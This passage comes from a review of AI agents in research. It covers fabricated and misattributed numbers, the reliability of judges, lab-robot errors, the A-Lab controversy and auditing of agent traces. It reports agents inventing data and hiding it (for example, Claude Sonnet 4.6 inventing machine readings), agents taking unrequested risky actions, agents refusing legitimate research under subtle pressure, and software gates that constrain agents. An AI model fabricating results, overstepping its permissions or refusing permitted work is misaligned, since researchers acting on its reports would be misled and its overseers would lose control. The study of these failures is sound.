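But the four-in-five figure may be too high, because the agents' files contain so many numbers that an invented one will often match something by chance. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues slightly altered the reported numbers, 88% of the altered values still appeared somewhere in the files. The unadjusted share of unsupported numbers with a match was almost the same, at 47 of 53. At least one of those matches looks like a coincidence. An agent reported that its method multiplied the number of quantum operations by 1.57, but the 1.57 in its files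 was a timer reading in seconds.

The count alone therefore can't rule out frequent fabrication. Cases like the baseline's 0.9992 are better evidence of misattribution, because the number matches a closely related run's result to four digits. Intent is also hard to infer from a number in the wrong place, which matters when an institution has to decide whether an error is misconduct.

### Another judge passes twice as many

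The judge in these results was GPT-6-Astra, the same model as the top-scoring agent. Language models sometimes favour their own output, so both the ranking and the number of passes need an independent check.

Lee and colleagues compared the judge with the scientists, who read anonymous papers by three of the agents. The judge agreed with all 41 points the scientists made about whether a paper had achieved its goal. But the scientists were reviewing papers, and an integrity verdict depends on the code and logs. They also read no papers by GPT-6-Astra.

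Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 of the submissions with Claude Opus 5.5, using the same instructions and criteria. Claude passed 12 of them on integrity, and GPT-6-Astra had passed six. The two judges agreed on 22 papers. Of the other eight, Claude passed seven and GPT-6-Astra passed one.

Both judges found that OpenAI's agents failed the fewest criteria, followed by Anthropic's and then the open-weight models, which anyone can download. An automatic check that doesn't use a language model also traced far more of the numbers in papers by OpenAI's agents. Self-preference is therefore unlikely to explain OpenAI's lead. Claude was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but with only 30 papers this could be chance.

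The number of passes is much less certain than the ranking. Under strict grading, changing the grade on one borderline criterion can change the verdict on a whole paper. Judges also don't always repeat their own verdicts. When Lee and colleagues had each judge grade 52 papers four times, GPT-6-Astra gave the same integrity verdict every time for 87% of them, and Claude Opus 5.5 for 69%.

No person reviewed the criteria on which the judges disagreed, so it isn't clear which judge was more accurate. The 21 passes shouldn't be doubled to 42, because Alfaqeeh and colleagues deliberately included papers that had passed. But even Claude, the more lenient judge, failed 18 of the 30, so there are serious doubts about these papers whichever judge is used.

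### When the task can't be done

An agent has no real result to report if the data it needs don't exist. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested how seven models, all now old, behave in such cases. An agent could honestly complete some of the 33 tasks, such as training a classifier on noisy data and reporting its accuracy, although the paper describes all of them as impossible to complete honestly.

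The abstract gives an "integrity problem rate" of 34.2%, which includes poor methods as well as misconduct. The researchers found misconduct in 36 of 231 runs (16%), including one by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12 by Kimi 2.5 Pro. No run was marked down for using test data improperly or reporting only flattering metrics, which fits Luo and colleagues' findings on older systems.

In one task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to analyse vibration data from industrial machines, but the file contained only column headings. It reported loading 2,400 rows, gave average vibration and temperature readings, named four machines that weren't in the file and recommended a maintenance schedule. It never mentioned that the data were invented.

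The instructions had pushed the agent toward this. They forbade "stopping or giving up due to errors, missing data, or uncertainty". The agent had a command for quitting, but the instructions described using it as "project failure".

Yang and colleagues tested the effect of this pressure on three tasks with missing data. They ran each model three times per task with the original instructions and three times without the ban on stopping. Agents made up data in 36 of 63 runs with the ban and 35 of 63 without it. They concealed this in 13 runs with the ban and two without it. So removing the pressure made the agents more open about inventing data, but no less likely to do it. The abstract says that all seven models invented data, but the run-by-run results show that GPT-5.2 invented none in its 18 runs.

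Simulated data have legitimate uses, and an agent that clearly labels them isn't fabricating results. But its conclusions must also reflect that the data are simulated. Yang and colleagues found that agents often disclosed a problem in a limitations section but left the main findings and recommendations unchanged. A manager who read only the maintenance schedule would still be acting on data from machines that don't exist.

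Making it easier to refuse can also lead agents to turn down legitimate research. *Diagnostic Foundation for Evaluating LLMs' Research Integrity as Co-Scientists* tested 18 model variants under increasing pressure, and at the highest level they failed about a third of integrity decisions. Explicit pressure led models to go along with misconduct, while subtler changes to the context more often led them to refuse legitimate research. An agent therefore has to distinguish an impossible task from one that is only difficult.

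### How often do people misreport numbers?

Human researchers also publish numbers that can't be right. In psychology, a program called statcheck recalculates p-values from the test statistics printed next to them. Nuijten and colleagues used it in 2016 to check roughly 250,000 p-values. Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that about half of the papers had at least one inconsistency, and they consider most such errors in human papers inadvertent.

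That half can't be compared directly with the 84% of agents' papers that failed on integrity, even though one error is enough to count against a paper in both cases. Statcheck tests only whether certain numbers in a paper agree with each other, so it wouldn't detect an author crediting a new method with the baseline's score if the statistics were consistent. The agents' papers had to satisfy about 18 criteria, and the judge could search all the files behind them.

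Journals seldom have access to such files for papers by people. Lee and colleagues didn't ask human scientists to carry out the same 15 studies, so there is no way to tell how many human papers would pass the same check.

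## What goes wrong when agents control laboratory instruments?

Anyone who has the code and data from a software experiment can run it again, but a laboratory log is weaker evidence of what happened. It can show that a robot received a command to dispense 100 microlitres of liquid, but it may look the same if the nozzle was clogged and nothing came out. As in software, early mistakes affect later steps, and by the time someone notices, the chemicals may be used up.

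### From an instruction to the next experiment

*AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2026) asked an agent in plain English to prepare a set of battery electrolytes. Each vial needed a lithium salt, a solvent and up to 1% of an additive, ethylene carbonate, in a total volume of 500 microlitres. A robot then had to heat and stir the vials at 40°C for 30 minutes.

That request ends with the mixed vials. If an agent also measured how well each electrolyte conducts electricity and then chose the next recipe, something could go wrong at every step:

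| Step | What should happen | A typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A person describes the experiment | The person doesn't mention the stirring speed |
| Protocol | The agent lists the steps in order | It leaves out the stirring |
| Amounts | The agent calculates what goes into each vial | It treats a diluted solution as pure |
| Machine commands | Software turns the steps into settings | The protocol needs a temperature the machine can't reach |
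| Physical action | The robot dispenses, heats and stirs | A nozzle clogs, or the robot moves on before the vials are warm |
| Measurement | An instrument records the conductivity | The sensor's readings creep upward during the day |
| Next decision | The agent chooses a new recipe | It reads a failed measurement as a conductivity of zero |

An impossible temperature is the least harmful of these errors if the machine rejects it. Most of the others still produce a number.

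Some agents miscalculated the amounts. The additive, ethylene carbonate, came as a 1% solution, but models without step-by-step reasoning treated the solution as pure. To reach 0.2% in 500 microlitres, a vial needs 1 microlitre of ethylene carbonate, which means 100 microlitres of the solution. An agent that treats the solution as pure adds only 1 microlitre of it, and the vial ends up with 0.002%. If the agent repeats this mistake in every vial, the planned range of 0% to 1% shrinks to 0% to 0.01%, and an experimenter would probably conclude that the additive has no effect.

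### Writing instructions for a robot

AutoLabs, a system from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States, writes instructions for Big Kahuna, a robot that dispenses, heats and stirs chemicals. Panapitiya and colleagues tested 20 versions of AutoLabs on five experiments, from simple calibration samples to timed reactions in two sets of vials, and ran each version ten times. The versions used one or both of two models that are now old, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini.

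The researchers compared the agents' procedures with ones written by hand. They measured errors in the amounts with a normalised root-mean-square error, taken over every chemical in every vial:

nRMSE = √(average of (agent's amount − correct amount)²) / (largest correct amount − smallest correct amount)

The best version scored about 0.03. According to the abstract, reasoning models reduced this error by more than 85% in complex tasks, but that is close to the best case. The average reduction was 75% for single agents and 83% for teams of specialised agents.

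A second score, F1, measures whether the agent listed the right steps:

F1 = 2 × matching steps / (steps in the agent's procedure + steps in the expert's procedure)

AutoLabs had an F1 score above 0.89 on difficult experiments with two sets of vials. An agent would score 0.90 if it and an expert each wrote 21 steps and 19 of them matched. F1 gives every step equal weight, so adding water in two portions, which is harmless, lowers the score about as much as forgetting to stir. F1 also ignores the amounts.

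Whether an agent left out a step depended heavily on whether the request mentioned it. Agents almost always included the step of cooling the vials to 25°C when the request mentioned it, but left it out about half the time otherwise. The test design is partly responsible, because agents that asked a question received only the reply "Please use your best judgment and proceed".

Long conversations also caused omissions. The lead author said in *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) that the model tended to lose track of its original instructions as a conversation grew. So the team split the work among several agents, each with its own instructions.

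Human help had mixed results. Three data scientists and software engineers answered the agent's questions without correcting its mistakes, and the procedures for the easier experiments were worse than with no human input. An expert on the robot improved most procedures but overlooked errors in two experiments. One procedure lacked a stirring command, and the other assigned caps and stirring speeds to the wrong vials.

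PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026) states that AutoLabs successfully translated every experiment into steps for the robot, but the physical robot carried out only the two simplest of the five procedures prepared with the expert. All five ran in a simulation in which the robot's arms didn't move. The scores compare written procedures, so they don't reflect physical faults such as a clogged nozzle. The 2025 preprint of *AutoLabs* called the system's accuracy "near-expert", while the published version says only that it approaches expert-written procedures on this benchmark.

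### Knowing the field and operating the microscope

An atomic force microscope maps a surface by moving a very fine tip across it. In *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy*, Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) built an agent that controls one by writing code, and tested it on AFMBench, a set of 100 tasks. The agent needed the part of its software that operates the microscope for 66 of the tasks, and the rest involved work such as analysing images.

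The researchers tested four models, all now old, and ran each task three times. GPT-4o failed in 29% of the runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 52%, Llama 3.3 in 61% and GPT-3.5 in 67%.

Claude's result was surprising because it had consistently beaten the other models on earlier tests of materials science questions. It also did nearly as well as GPT-4o on tasks that required only the instrument's documentation (85% against 88%). Knowledge of materials science therefore did not predict skill at operating the instrument, though the comparison covers only four models. Claude's main weakness was in coordination rather than in handling the microscope. More than half of its failures came from giving a job to the wrong specialised agent, such as sending an experimental procedure to the one that analyses data.

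Some agents also did things nobody had asked for, which Mandal and colleagues call "sleepwalking". When GPT-4o was supposed only to change the cantilever, the tiny arm that holds the tip, it also moved the tip in ways that could have been risky. An agent can do this and still get the right result, so a test that scores only the result would miss it.

The system also completed five experiments that normally need an expert. In one, it adjusted the microscope's feedback settings over 45 images until the forward and backward scans of a surface closely matched. In another, it measured friction on graphite at six force settings and plotted the results without further help.

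### Long campaigns that worked

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a much larger success. They connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to find cheaper recipes for making a protein by cell-free synthesis, which uses machinery extracted from cells instead of living cells. GPT-5 designed a batch of reactions, the laboratory ran it, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. Over six rounds, they tested more than 36,000 reactions and cut the cost of producing the protein by about 40%.

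Before the laboratory ran each design, software checked that the equipment could carry it out, which prevents errors such as impossible volumes. People still handled the reagents and helped improve the protocols. The result covers only one protein and one type of cell extract, so other proteins might need different recipes.

Lasers in quantum computers have to stay at an exact frequency. A disturbance can push a laser into a neighbouring mode, where it is stable but has the wrong wavelength. QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) describes such a laser as "looking locked", so a program that checks only for stability would report success.

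QuEra, which builds these computers, gave the problem to Claude. Claude used the Model Hardware Standard, a specification for operating physical devices, which Anthropic began developing with the HHMI Janelia Research Campus. The agent tried recovery methods on a test system and wrote a program that reports success only when the laser is locked and a separate reference confirms the wavelength.

The program recovered the laser in 695 of 700 trials covering seven kinds of disturbance. Recovery took at most about 14 seconds, compared with five to ten minutes for a human expert. The program did not report success in the five trials where it failed. It also recovered the laser after all 43 spontaneous mode changes.

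Claude then tuned the laser's twelve feedback settings to reduce noise. QuEra checked the result with an instrument Claude had not used for tuning. This check matters because an agent can improve the reading it is optimising without improving the laser. Claude's settings matched a specialist's across most of the range and also suppressed a resonance the specialist had missed.

These figures come from the company. The recovery program is ordinary software that runs without an agent, so the 700 trials tested what Claude had built, not how Claude makes decisions during operation. While Claude was developing the program, a laser expert stopped it more than once from pursuing ideas that looked right but weren't. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, similarly conclude that self-driving laboratories have worked within set bounds, but that the evidence doesn't yet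 show they can run reliably without supervision.

### Declining to give a value

QuEra's program was right not to report success when recovery failed. An agent that analyses measurements faces a similar choice when a spectrum doesn't contain the value it is looking for.

Wakabayashi and Ogawa (2026), in *Autonomous adaptive spectral analysis with an LLM agent for self-driving laboratories*, tested this on 203 films of gallium oxide, a semiconductor, from an earlier self-driving campaign. The aim was to find each film's Urbach energy, *E*ᵤ, which describes how gradually light absorption fades just below the energy where the material starts to absorb strongly. A lower value usually means a more orderly film. If α is the absorption and *E* the energy of the light, then in this region

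ln α = *E* / *E*ᵤ + constant

A plot of ln α against *E* should therefore contain a straight stretch, whose slope gives the Urbach energy. A fixed script searched each spectrum for a stretch of at least eight points that a line fitted with an R² of at least 0.995 (1 is a perfect fit). It found such a stretch in 183 of the 203 spectra.

An agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol then examined each spectrum. Where the script had failed, the agent could move the fitting window or slightly loosen the R² threshold, with up to three attempts. It could not change the data or the formula. It recovered a value for 16 of the 20 and declined to give one for the other four.

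One of those four had broad shoulders and several changes of slope, with no clear straight section. An agent with enough freedom to adjust the fit could probably have found a few points that lie near a line. The result would have looked like an Urbach energy but would not have described any real property of the film.

In a self-driving laboratory, that number would help decide which film to grow next. A falsely low value could lead the laboratory to try poor conditions next, and a falsely high one could lead it to avoid good conditions. Declining to report a value is the right behaviour because it avoids both errors and can prompt the laboratory to repeat the measurement.

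The 16 recovered values are plausible but unconfirmed, because Wakabayashi and Ogawa had no independent measurements to compare them with. For nine of them, the agent only lowered the R² threshold, to between 0.989 and 0.994. The change is small, but relaxing a rule after a result has failed it is a form of analytic flexibility. The agent could make adjustments only within limits and recorded each one, which makes this flexibility easier to check.

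The agent also accepted all 183 values from the original script. The study doesn't show whether the agent would notice a fit that finishes normally but is wrong. Critics alleged this kind of error in the A-Lab's reading of diffraction patterns.

An agent can also recognise that a measurement went wrong before the data reached analysis. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) had an agent compare 28 small reactions, most of them testing ways to make a dye. Two gave no usable data, and the agent flagged them as possible failed transfers, where the instrument had not drawn up the sample properly. If it had recorded a yield of zero instead, the researchers might have wrongly rejected those reaction conditions.

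### A detector that drifts

A reading can also be wrong without any sign of failure. Suppose an agent is looking for the best temperature for a reaction. It starts at 60°C and tries one degree more in each run, up to 80°C. Temperature actually makes no difference, and the true yield is always 50%. But the detector drifts, and with each run its reading rises by 0.5% of the correct value:

reading in run *n* = 50 × [1 + 0.005 × (*n* − 1)]

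The instrument reads 50.0 on the first run and 55.0 on the 21st, so the last candidate looks 10% better than the first. The agent might report that heating improves the yield.

An adaptive agent is especially likely to make this mistake. It tries a slightly higher temperature, sees a slightly better result and continues in the same direction. Temperature and run number then rise together, so no analysis of these 21 numbers can show whether heat or detector drift raised the readings. Drift can also hide a harmful change. If heating to 80°C cut the true yield by 6%, the last run would still read 51.7, about 3% higher than the first.

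Interleaved controls expose the problem. Suppose the agent measures the same stable reference sample, with a true value of 50, in runs 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21, and tests candidates in between:

| Run | 1 | 6 | 11 | 16 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading of the unchanged control | 50.00 | 51.25 | 52.50 | 53.75 | 55.00 |

The control hasn't changed, so the detector must have. A candidate in run 20 would read 54.75, but so would the control if the agent measured it then, so the candidate is no better than the control. The control has to be stable, because a sample that slowly breaks down could cancel out the drift. It also has to go through every step that might be at fault. A ready-made sample skips the dispenser, so it can reveal a drifting detector but not a clogging dispenser.

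The agent can also protect against drift by testing the 21 temperatures in random order, so that some high temperatures come early and some low ones late. On average, the drift then affects both ends of the range equally. It adds scatter of about 3% instead, which can hide a small real effect but is much less likely to create a false trend. Plotting the readings against run number would also show the steady rise.

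An agent that chooses each experiment from the last result can't randomise the whole series in advance, but it can choose several candidates at a time, run them in random order and include a control in each batch. At the very least, it should remeasure the first candidate and the apparent best one back to back. In the example without controls, the first candidate would then read 55.25 in run 22 and the last 55.50 in run 23, so the apparent advantage would fall from 10% to about 0.5%.

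Chemists can also add a known amount of another substance, called an internal standard, to every sample. If drift affects both signals equally, it cancels out when the agent divides one by the other. The agent in Liu and colleagues' study used this method. Its best oxidant produced more than ten times as much dye as any other, far more than a 10% drift could explain. Three of the others differed by about as much as the measurement uncertainty of about 13%, and Liu and colleagues did not rank them.

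### Limits on what reaches the instrument

A wrong command from an agent can immediately waste samples or damage equipment, so some laboratories check commands before they reach the instrument. Instrument drift can still spoil an experiment even when every command is correct.

AutoLabs relies largely on written instructions to the model to keep its procedures within the robot's limits. Panapitiya and colleagues acknowledge that these instructions don't guarantee compliance, and a person has to verify each procedure before it runs. Mandal and colleagues withheld the documentation for operations that could seriously damage the microscope, such as laser alignment. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that enforces a boundary between human authorisation and agent decisions for each operation in a trapped-ion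 experiment.

Liu and colleagues' system, published in November 2026, puts the limits in software that the agent can't bypass. The agent, running on Claude Opus 5, chose which samples to send to an instrument that separates a mixture and identifies its components by mass. Each request had to pass several stages:

1. Before the experiment, a researcher approves the goal, method, permitted samples and maximum number of injections. The researcher then separately switches on the agent's permission to act.
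2. Software on the laboratory server compares each request with these limits and checks that nobody has activated the emergency stop.
3. A second service confirms that the sample exists and belongs to a project the user may access, then records the planned measurement.
4. The computer beside the instrument checks that the method is on its approved list, that nobody else is using the instrument and that there is room in the queue.

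When a request fails a check, the agent can see why and try something else. During the experiment, the checks refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls. One refusal stopped an injection that the agent requested before the researcher had switched on permission. The other 11 were mostly routine conflicts, such as a sample already in the queue or another session using the instrument. These cases show that the checks worked in ordinary use, but the agent never asked for an unapproved method, and Liu and colleagues did not test the emergency stop.

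In the same experiment, the researcher approved a limit of 20 injections, then about 20 minutes later decided to measure every sample and raised the limit to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved plan, so the change went straight into the database, outside the approval process. The agent stayed within the new limit, but the episode shows that someone can change a software limit without approval if the record that stores it isn't secure.

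Liu and colleagues describe their checks as "operational rather than chemical". The software can block an unapproved method, but it doesn't check whether a proposed reaction is dangerous. It also can't verify that a vial's contents match its label, so if someone fills an approved vial with the wrong liquid, a request to measure it can pass every check.

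## Did a robotic laboratory in Berkeley make the new materials it reported?

In November 2023, a paper in *Nature* reported that the A-Lab, a self-driving laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, had made 41 new inorganic compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Within months, a group of outside chemists concluded that none of them was new. *Nature* corrected the paper in January 2026. It now reports 36 successes out of 57 targets and no longer claims the compounds are new to science.

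The A-Lab of 2023 was not a language-model agent. It combined several specialised machine learning models with a search algorithm. But it read its own measurements and used them to choose its next experiment, and an agent that does the same can make the same mistakes. The A-Lab itself now gives this job to an AI agent, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*

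### From a database to a powder

In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) took their targets from the Materials Project, a database of calculated crystal structures. They looked for materials that should be stable but were missing from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a large catalogue of known crystals. They also removed any composition listed in a handbook or in a dataset of recipes from more than 24,000 papers. Of the 432 remaining candidates, 146 were predicted to be stable in air, and the team picked those with readily available ingredients.

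For each target, one model suggested up to five recipes based on similar materials in the literature, and another predicted the furnace temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and measured it with X-rays. If the target made up less than half of the product, a search algorithm used the reactions seen so far to propose other ingredients or temperatures. The lab tried 353 recipes, and about 30% of them produced their target.

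### Reading a diffraction pattern

The atoms in a crystal form a repeating pattern that scatters X-rays strongly at certain angles, producing peaks in the measurement. The positions of the peaks depend on the spacing of the pattern, and their heights depend on which atoms sit where. Chemists identify a powder by comparing its peaks with those of known structures. Mixtures are harder to identify because the peaks of all their components appear together.

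The A-Lab did this in two steps. First, a neural network trained for each target identified the compounds in the powder. The lab had no measured pattern for the target, so it trained the network on patterns simulated from the target's calculated structure.

A second program then carried out Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the sample until its calculated pattern matches the measured one. A common measure of the remaining mismatch is

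*R*wp = √[ Σ *w* (measured − calculated)² / Σ *w* (measured)² ]

The sums run over all measured angles, and *w* gives more weight to the more precise readings. The program had learned by trial and error, with a reward for lowering *R*wp in few steps. In their supplement, Szymanski and colleagues report that they trained it on eight patterns, all from samples of one compound, and tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds.

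A low *R*wp means that the chosen compounds fit the data. It doesn't rule out that other compounds would fit equally well.

### Ordered and disordered crystals

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, raised concerns on social media soon after the paper appeared. He also wrote to *Nature*, according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*. He then joined Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others for a full reanalysis, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The most common problem they found was that the A-Lab's analysis had not dealt properly with disorder.

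An ordered crystal of two metals is like a chessboard with magnesium atoms on all the white squares and nickel atoms on all the black ones. In a disordered crystal, any square can hold either metal. The squares still form a regular grid, so it is still a crystal, but the metals are distributed at random. Such disorder is common when two metals have a similar size and charge.

The Materials Project contains only ordered structures, because the calculations behind it can't place half a magnesium atom at a site in a crystal. If chemists have been making a disordered compound for decades, the database may list an ordered version that nobody has ever seen, and that version looks like a new material.

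Ordering the metals in a crystal, so that each occupies its own sites, can add small peaks to the X-ray diffraction pattern or change the heights of existing ones. These changes are hard to detect when the metals have similar numbers of electrons, because X-rays scatter from electrons. One of the A-Lab's targets, Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, differs from a known compound only in having its tin and antimony ordered. Tin and antimony are neighbours in the periodic table, so the two versions have nearly identical patterns. Chemists reported the disordered version in 1986 as Pb₂SnSbO₆.₅, which is the same formula divided by two.

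Leeman and colleagues could fit the A-Lab's measurement with the known compound and some tin oxide. They argue that when a known material explains the data, chemists shouldn't conclude they have made a new one.

### A missing peak

Sometimes the pattern can distinguish the two versions, as with Mg₃NiO₄. The A-Lab failed to make this compound, but the team then obtained it by regrinding and reheating the lab's sample by hand. In the predicted structure, magnesium and nickel each have their own positions. Leeman and colleagues checked whether the powder matched:

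1. The predicted order would produce an extra peak at an angle of about 21.1°. The measured pattern has no such peak, so there is no sign that the metals are ordered.
2. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide have the same crystal structure and can mix in any proportion. The repeating unit is a cube whose edge shrinks steadily from 4.214 ångströms in pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 in pure nickel oxide. (An ångström is a tenth of a nanometre.) In the team's sample, the edge was 4.203. The share of nickel among the metal atoms is therefore about (4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.26.
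3. The target has one nickel atom for every three magnesium atoms, a share of 0.25. The powder therefore had the right metals in the right proportions, but mixed at random.

Chemists have studied such mixtures for many years. The A-Lab team's corrected supplement cites a 1992 paper that covers this exact composition.

Szymanski and colleagues still count the compound as a success because they accept a partially disordered version of a target. They argue that this is reasonable when the database can't represent disorder. Leeman and colleagues object that order affects properties such as magnetism and conductivity, so making a known disordered compound doesn't confirm the prediction of a new ordered one.

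### How many compounds had problems?

Leeman and colleagues examined the 36 compounds that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes, including the two it had finished by hand. For 24 of them, they found no evidence of the predicted order, and a disordered version was already known. In 18 cases the fit was too poor to support any conclusion, and three compounds were already known in the form the A-Lab reported. Some compounds had more than one of these problems.

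The A-Lab's fit for Ba₂ZrSnO₆, for example, left several clear peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues could account for all the obvious peaks with two unreacted ingredients and two known compounds. One of those compounds was a disordered version of the target, but it made up only 21% of the sample by weight. In another case, the A-Lab's scans started at 10°, so they could not have detected the peak at 9.3° that would have revealed the predicted order.

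The critics agreed that the A-Lab had probably made three targets as predicted, but found earlier reports of all three. The most convincing target was CaFe₂P₂O₉, which another team described as a natural mineral in 2023, after the A-Lab team had submitted its paper.

The reanalysis by Leeman and colleagues also has limits. They reconstructed the measurements from published graphs, didn't refit every compound, and don't claim their own fits are definitive. In many cases they show only that the evidence for a new material is missing, not that the material is absent.

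### Where 43, 41, 40 and 36 come from

Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023 with additional data that he said confirmed the compounds. Chemistry World (2024) reports that he readily accepted that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. That aim explains the imperfect fits, but not the paper's description of the materials as novel.

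Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published a formal correction two years later. In *Author Correction*, they report that they reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand and that reviewers checked the new analysis. The analysis supported 36 of the 40 reported successes. The other four were inconclusive because known compounds could produce similar patterns.

The number 36 appears in both the critique and the correction, but it counts different things:

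| Number of compounds | What it includes |
|---|---|
| 41 | Successes the A-Lab reported in 2023, out of 58 targets |
| 43 | The 41, plus two that people made by regrinding or reheating |
| 36 in the critique | The 43, minus seven "partial successes" in which the target was less than half of the product |
| 40 | The 41, minus Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, which was in the training data by mistake |
| 36 in the correction | The 40, minus the four inconclusive compounds |

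Removing Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ also reduced the number of targets from 58 to 57, and the success rate fell from 71% to 63%. The summary line in the PubMed Central version of the paper still includes the claim that the lab discovered 41 novel compounds.

### Were the targets made?

For each of the 36 compounds, the team could get a satisfactory fit only by including the target. This is good evidence that the powders contain something with roughly the right composition and structure. Many samples also contain large amounts of by-products. At least three of the seven partial successes must be among the 36, since no more than four can be among the four inconclusive compounds.

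The correction doesn't settle whether the lab made the ordered structures that the database predicted, because a disordered version still counts as a success. Much of the disagreement is therefore about definitions. The A-Lab team and its critics can agree on what a disordered powder is, but the team calls it a success and the critics call it a known compound. They disagree about the chemistry where the critics explain a pattern entirely with other compounds. The critique appeared nearly two years before the correction, so it doesn't address the team's new analysis.

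### Were they new?

The correction withdraws the claim that the materials were new. It says that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". Few readers would have understood "novel materials" in the original title that way, and the title now says "inorganic materials" instead.

The corrected supplement lists earlier reports of the same or a closely related composition for 38 of the 42 compounds that the lab or the team originally reported making and that remain in the paper. Some of these reports describe a different structure or a slightly different ratio of elements, so the list alone doesn't prove that all 38 were known. But it leaves little support for the original claim of dozens of discoveries.

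Materials that are "new to the platform" are still useful because they test whether the system can find a recipe for a material it has never seen, much as hidden test data show whether a model can handle new examples. Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ had to be removed because it was in the training data, which is data leakage. Passing this test shows skill at planning a synthesis, but a chemist who wants to know whether a material is new has to search the literature, including for disordered versions and formulas written another way.

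### Could the automated analysis tell?

By the team's own count, the platform reached the right conclusion in 36 of 40 cases (90%). This figure covers only reported successes, so it doesn't show how often the lab made a target without recognising it. The team also counted disordered versions of a target as correct, so the figure doesn't measure whether the software can detect order. People analysed the data by hand when the automated fit was poor, so the 2023 results were not purely automatic.

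A correct conclusion can also rest on a bad fit. Palgrave told Chemistry World that the automated refinement was at "completely novice human level". Szymanski and colleagues now write that the software is generally reliable at identifying the main compound in a sample but may not identify mixtures conclusively. That may be good enough for choosing the next recipe, but a claim of discovery needs stronger evidence. A misidentification can also end the search for a recipe too early, because the lab stops working on a target once its software estimates that more than half of the product is the right compound.

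The robot scientist Adam had a similar problem. Its model of yeast could not represent the kind of regulation that may have explained its results, so Adam could not choose that explanation. A language-model agent could search the literature for disordered versions of its target, but where two structures give nearly the same X-ray pattern, it would need another measurement to tell them apart. Chemists have used neutron diffraction, for example, to find out how nickel and zinc are arranged in compounds related to some of the A-Lab's targets.

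For now, someone with experience has to check the results. Leonel da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026), in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, worry that young researchers who train in automated laboratories won't acquire the practical knowledge to recognise a wrong result. Leeman and colleagues raise a more immediate problem, which is that a robotic laboratory may be no faster than an ordinary one if people have to analyse every sample.

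## Can AI reviewers and automatic checks catch these mistakes?

Outside chemists checked the A-Lab's results by hand, and it took them months to get through three dozen compounds. Agents write papers far faster than people can check them at that pace, so developers increasingly leave the checking to software or to other agents. How much a reviewer can find depends on what it has to work with:

| Check | A mistake it can find | A mistake it can miss |
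|---|---|---|
| Reading the paper | A worse score described as an improvement | A method that the code never used |
| Reading the trace and code | A winner picked by its test score | A bug that looks right on the page |
| Rerunning the work | A result that disappears with a new seed or fresh data | A badly chosen question or comparison |

Rerunning the same code on the same data repeats any mistakes, so to catch them a rerun has to change something, such as the random seed, the test data or a suspicious line of code.

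### What the trace adds

Luo and colleagues measured how much a reviewer gains from seeing the trace and code as well as the paper. They assembled 200 cases for each of the four pitfalls they had studied, half of which contained the pitfall, and asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether it was present. The model was right 51% of the time with the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the trace and code.

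Accuracy on data leakage rose most, from 45.5% to 80%, because leakage is visible in the code that splits the data. Accuracy on post-hoc selection rose from 53.5% to 70%. If an agent runs five experiments and reports only one, the other four are missing from the paper but listed in the trace.

The gain may be smaller in practice. Real cases of leakage and metric misuse were rare, so the researchers planted some in the code and logs of existing projects. If a paper was written before the flaw was planted, nobody could find the flaw by reading the paper. The model is also old, and even with the full record it raised false alarms on 30% of the clean cases.

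Scientists already use agents to read records in this way. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes audit agents that answer questions about a project's code and saved results. The team used them to prevent test-set leakage and detect prohibited downloads.

### 936 agents check each other's work

*A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, tested agents as checkers on a much larger scale. Maier (2026) describes the experiment in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. For twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories shared a preprint server and chat rooms. They wrote 936 studies with code and data, and reviewed each other's work. People chose the topics and set the budgets, but they were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Most of the studies were about small open-weight language models, so other agents could check a result by running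 the code.

Some of the agents' habits were very good. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents openly corrected themselves before their papers came out, without being required to, making 32 corrections in total. Agents reported support for their main hypothesis in only 22.6% of all the studies, which suggests that they were not just reporting whatever looked like success. Negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, which probably helped.

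The agents also kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to their source files. When audit agents recomputed headline findings from those files, they reproduced every claim they tested. This is a much better result than in the *Into the Unknown* benchmark, where most papers had numbers that contradicted the evidence. But an audit of saved files checks only whether the paper matches the files, so it will also reproduce the results of a flawed experiment.

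The agents were worse at interpreting their numbers. Of 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68% treated a non-significant result as proof that no effect existed. Suppose a new method scores 10 points higher than the old one, with a 95% interval from −5 to 25. The difference is not significant, but the data are compatible with a large improvement, so the study was too small to show whether the new method is better. Human researchers often make this mistake too. At one point, agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

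### Were the agents more rigorous than people?

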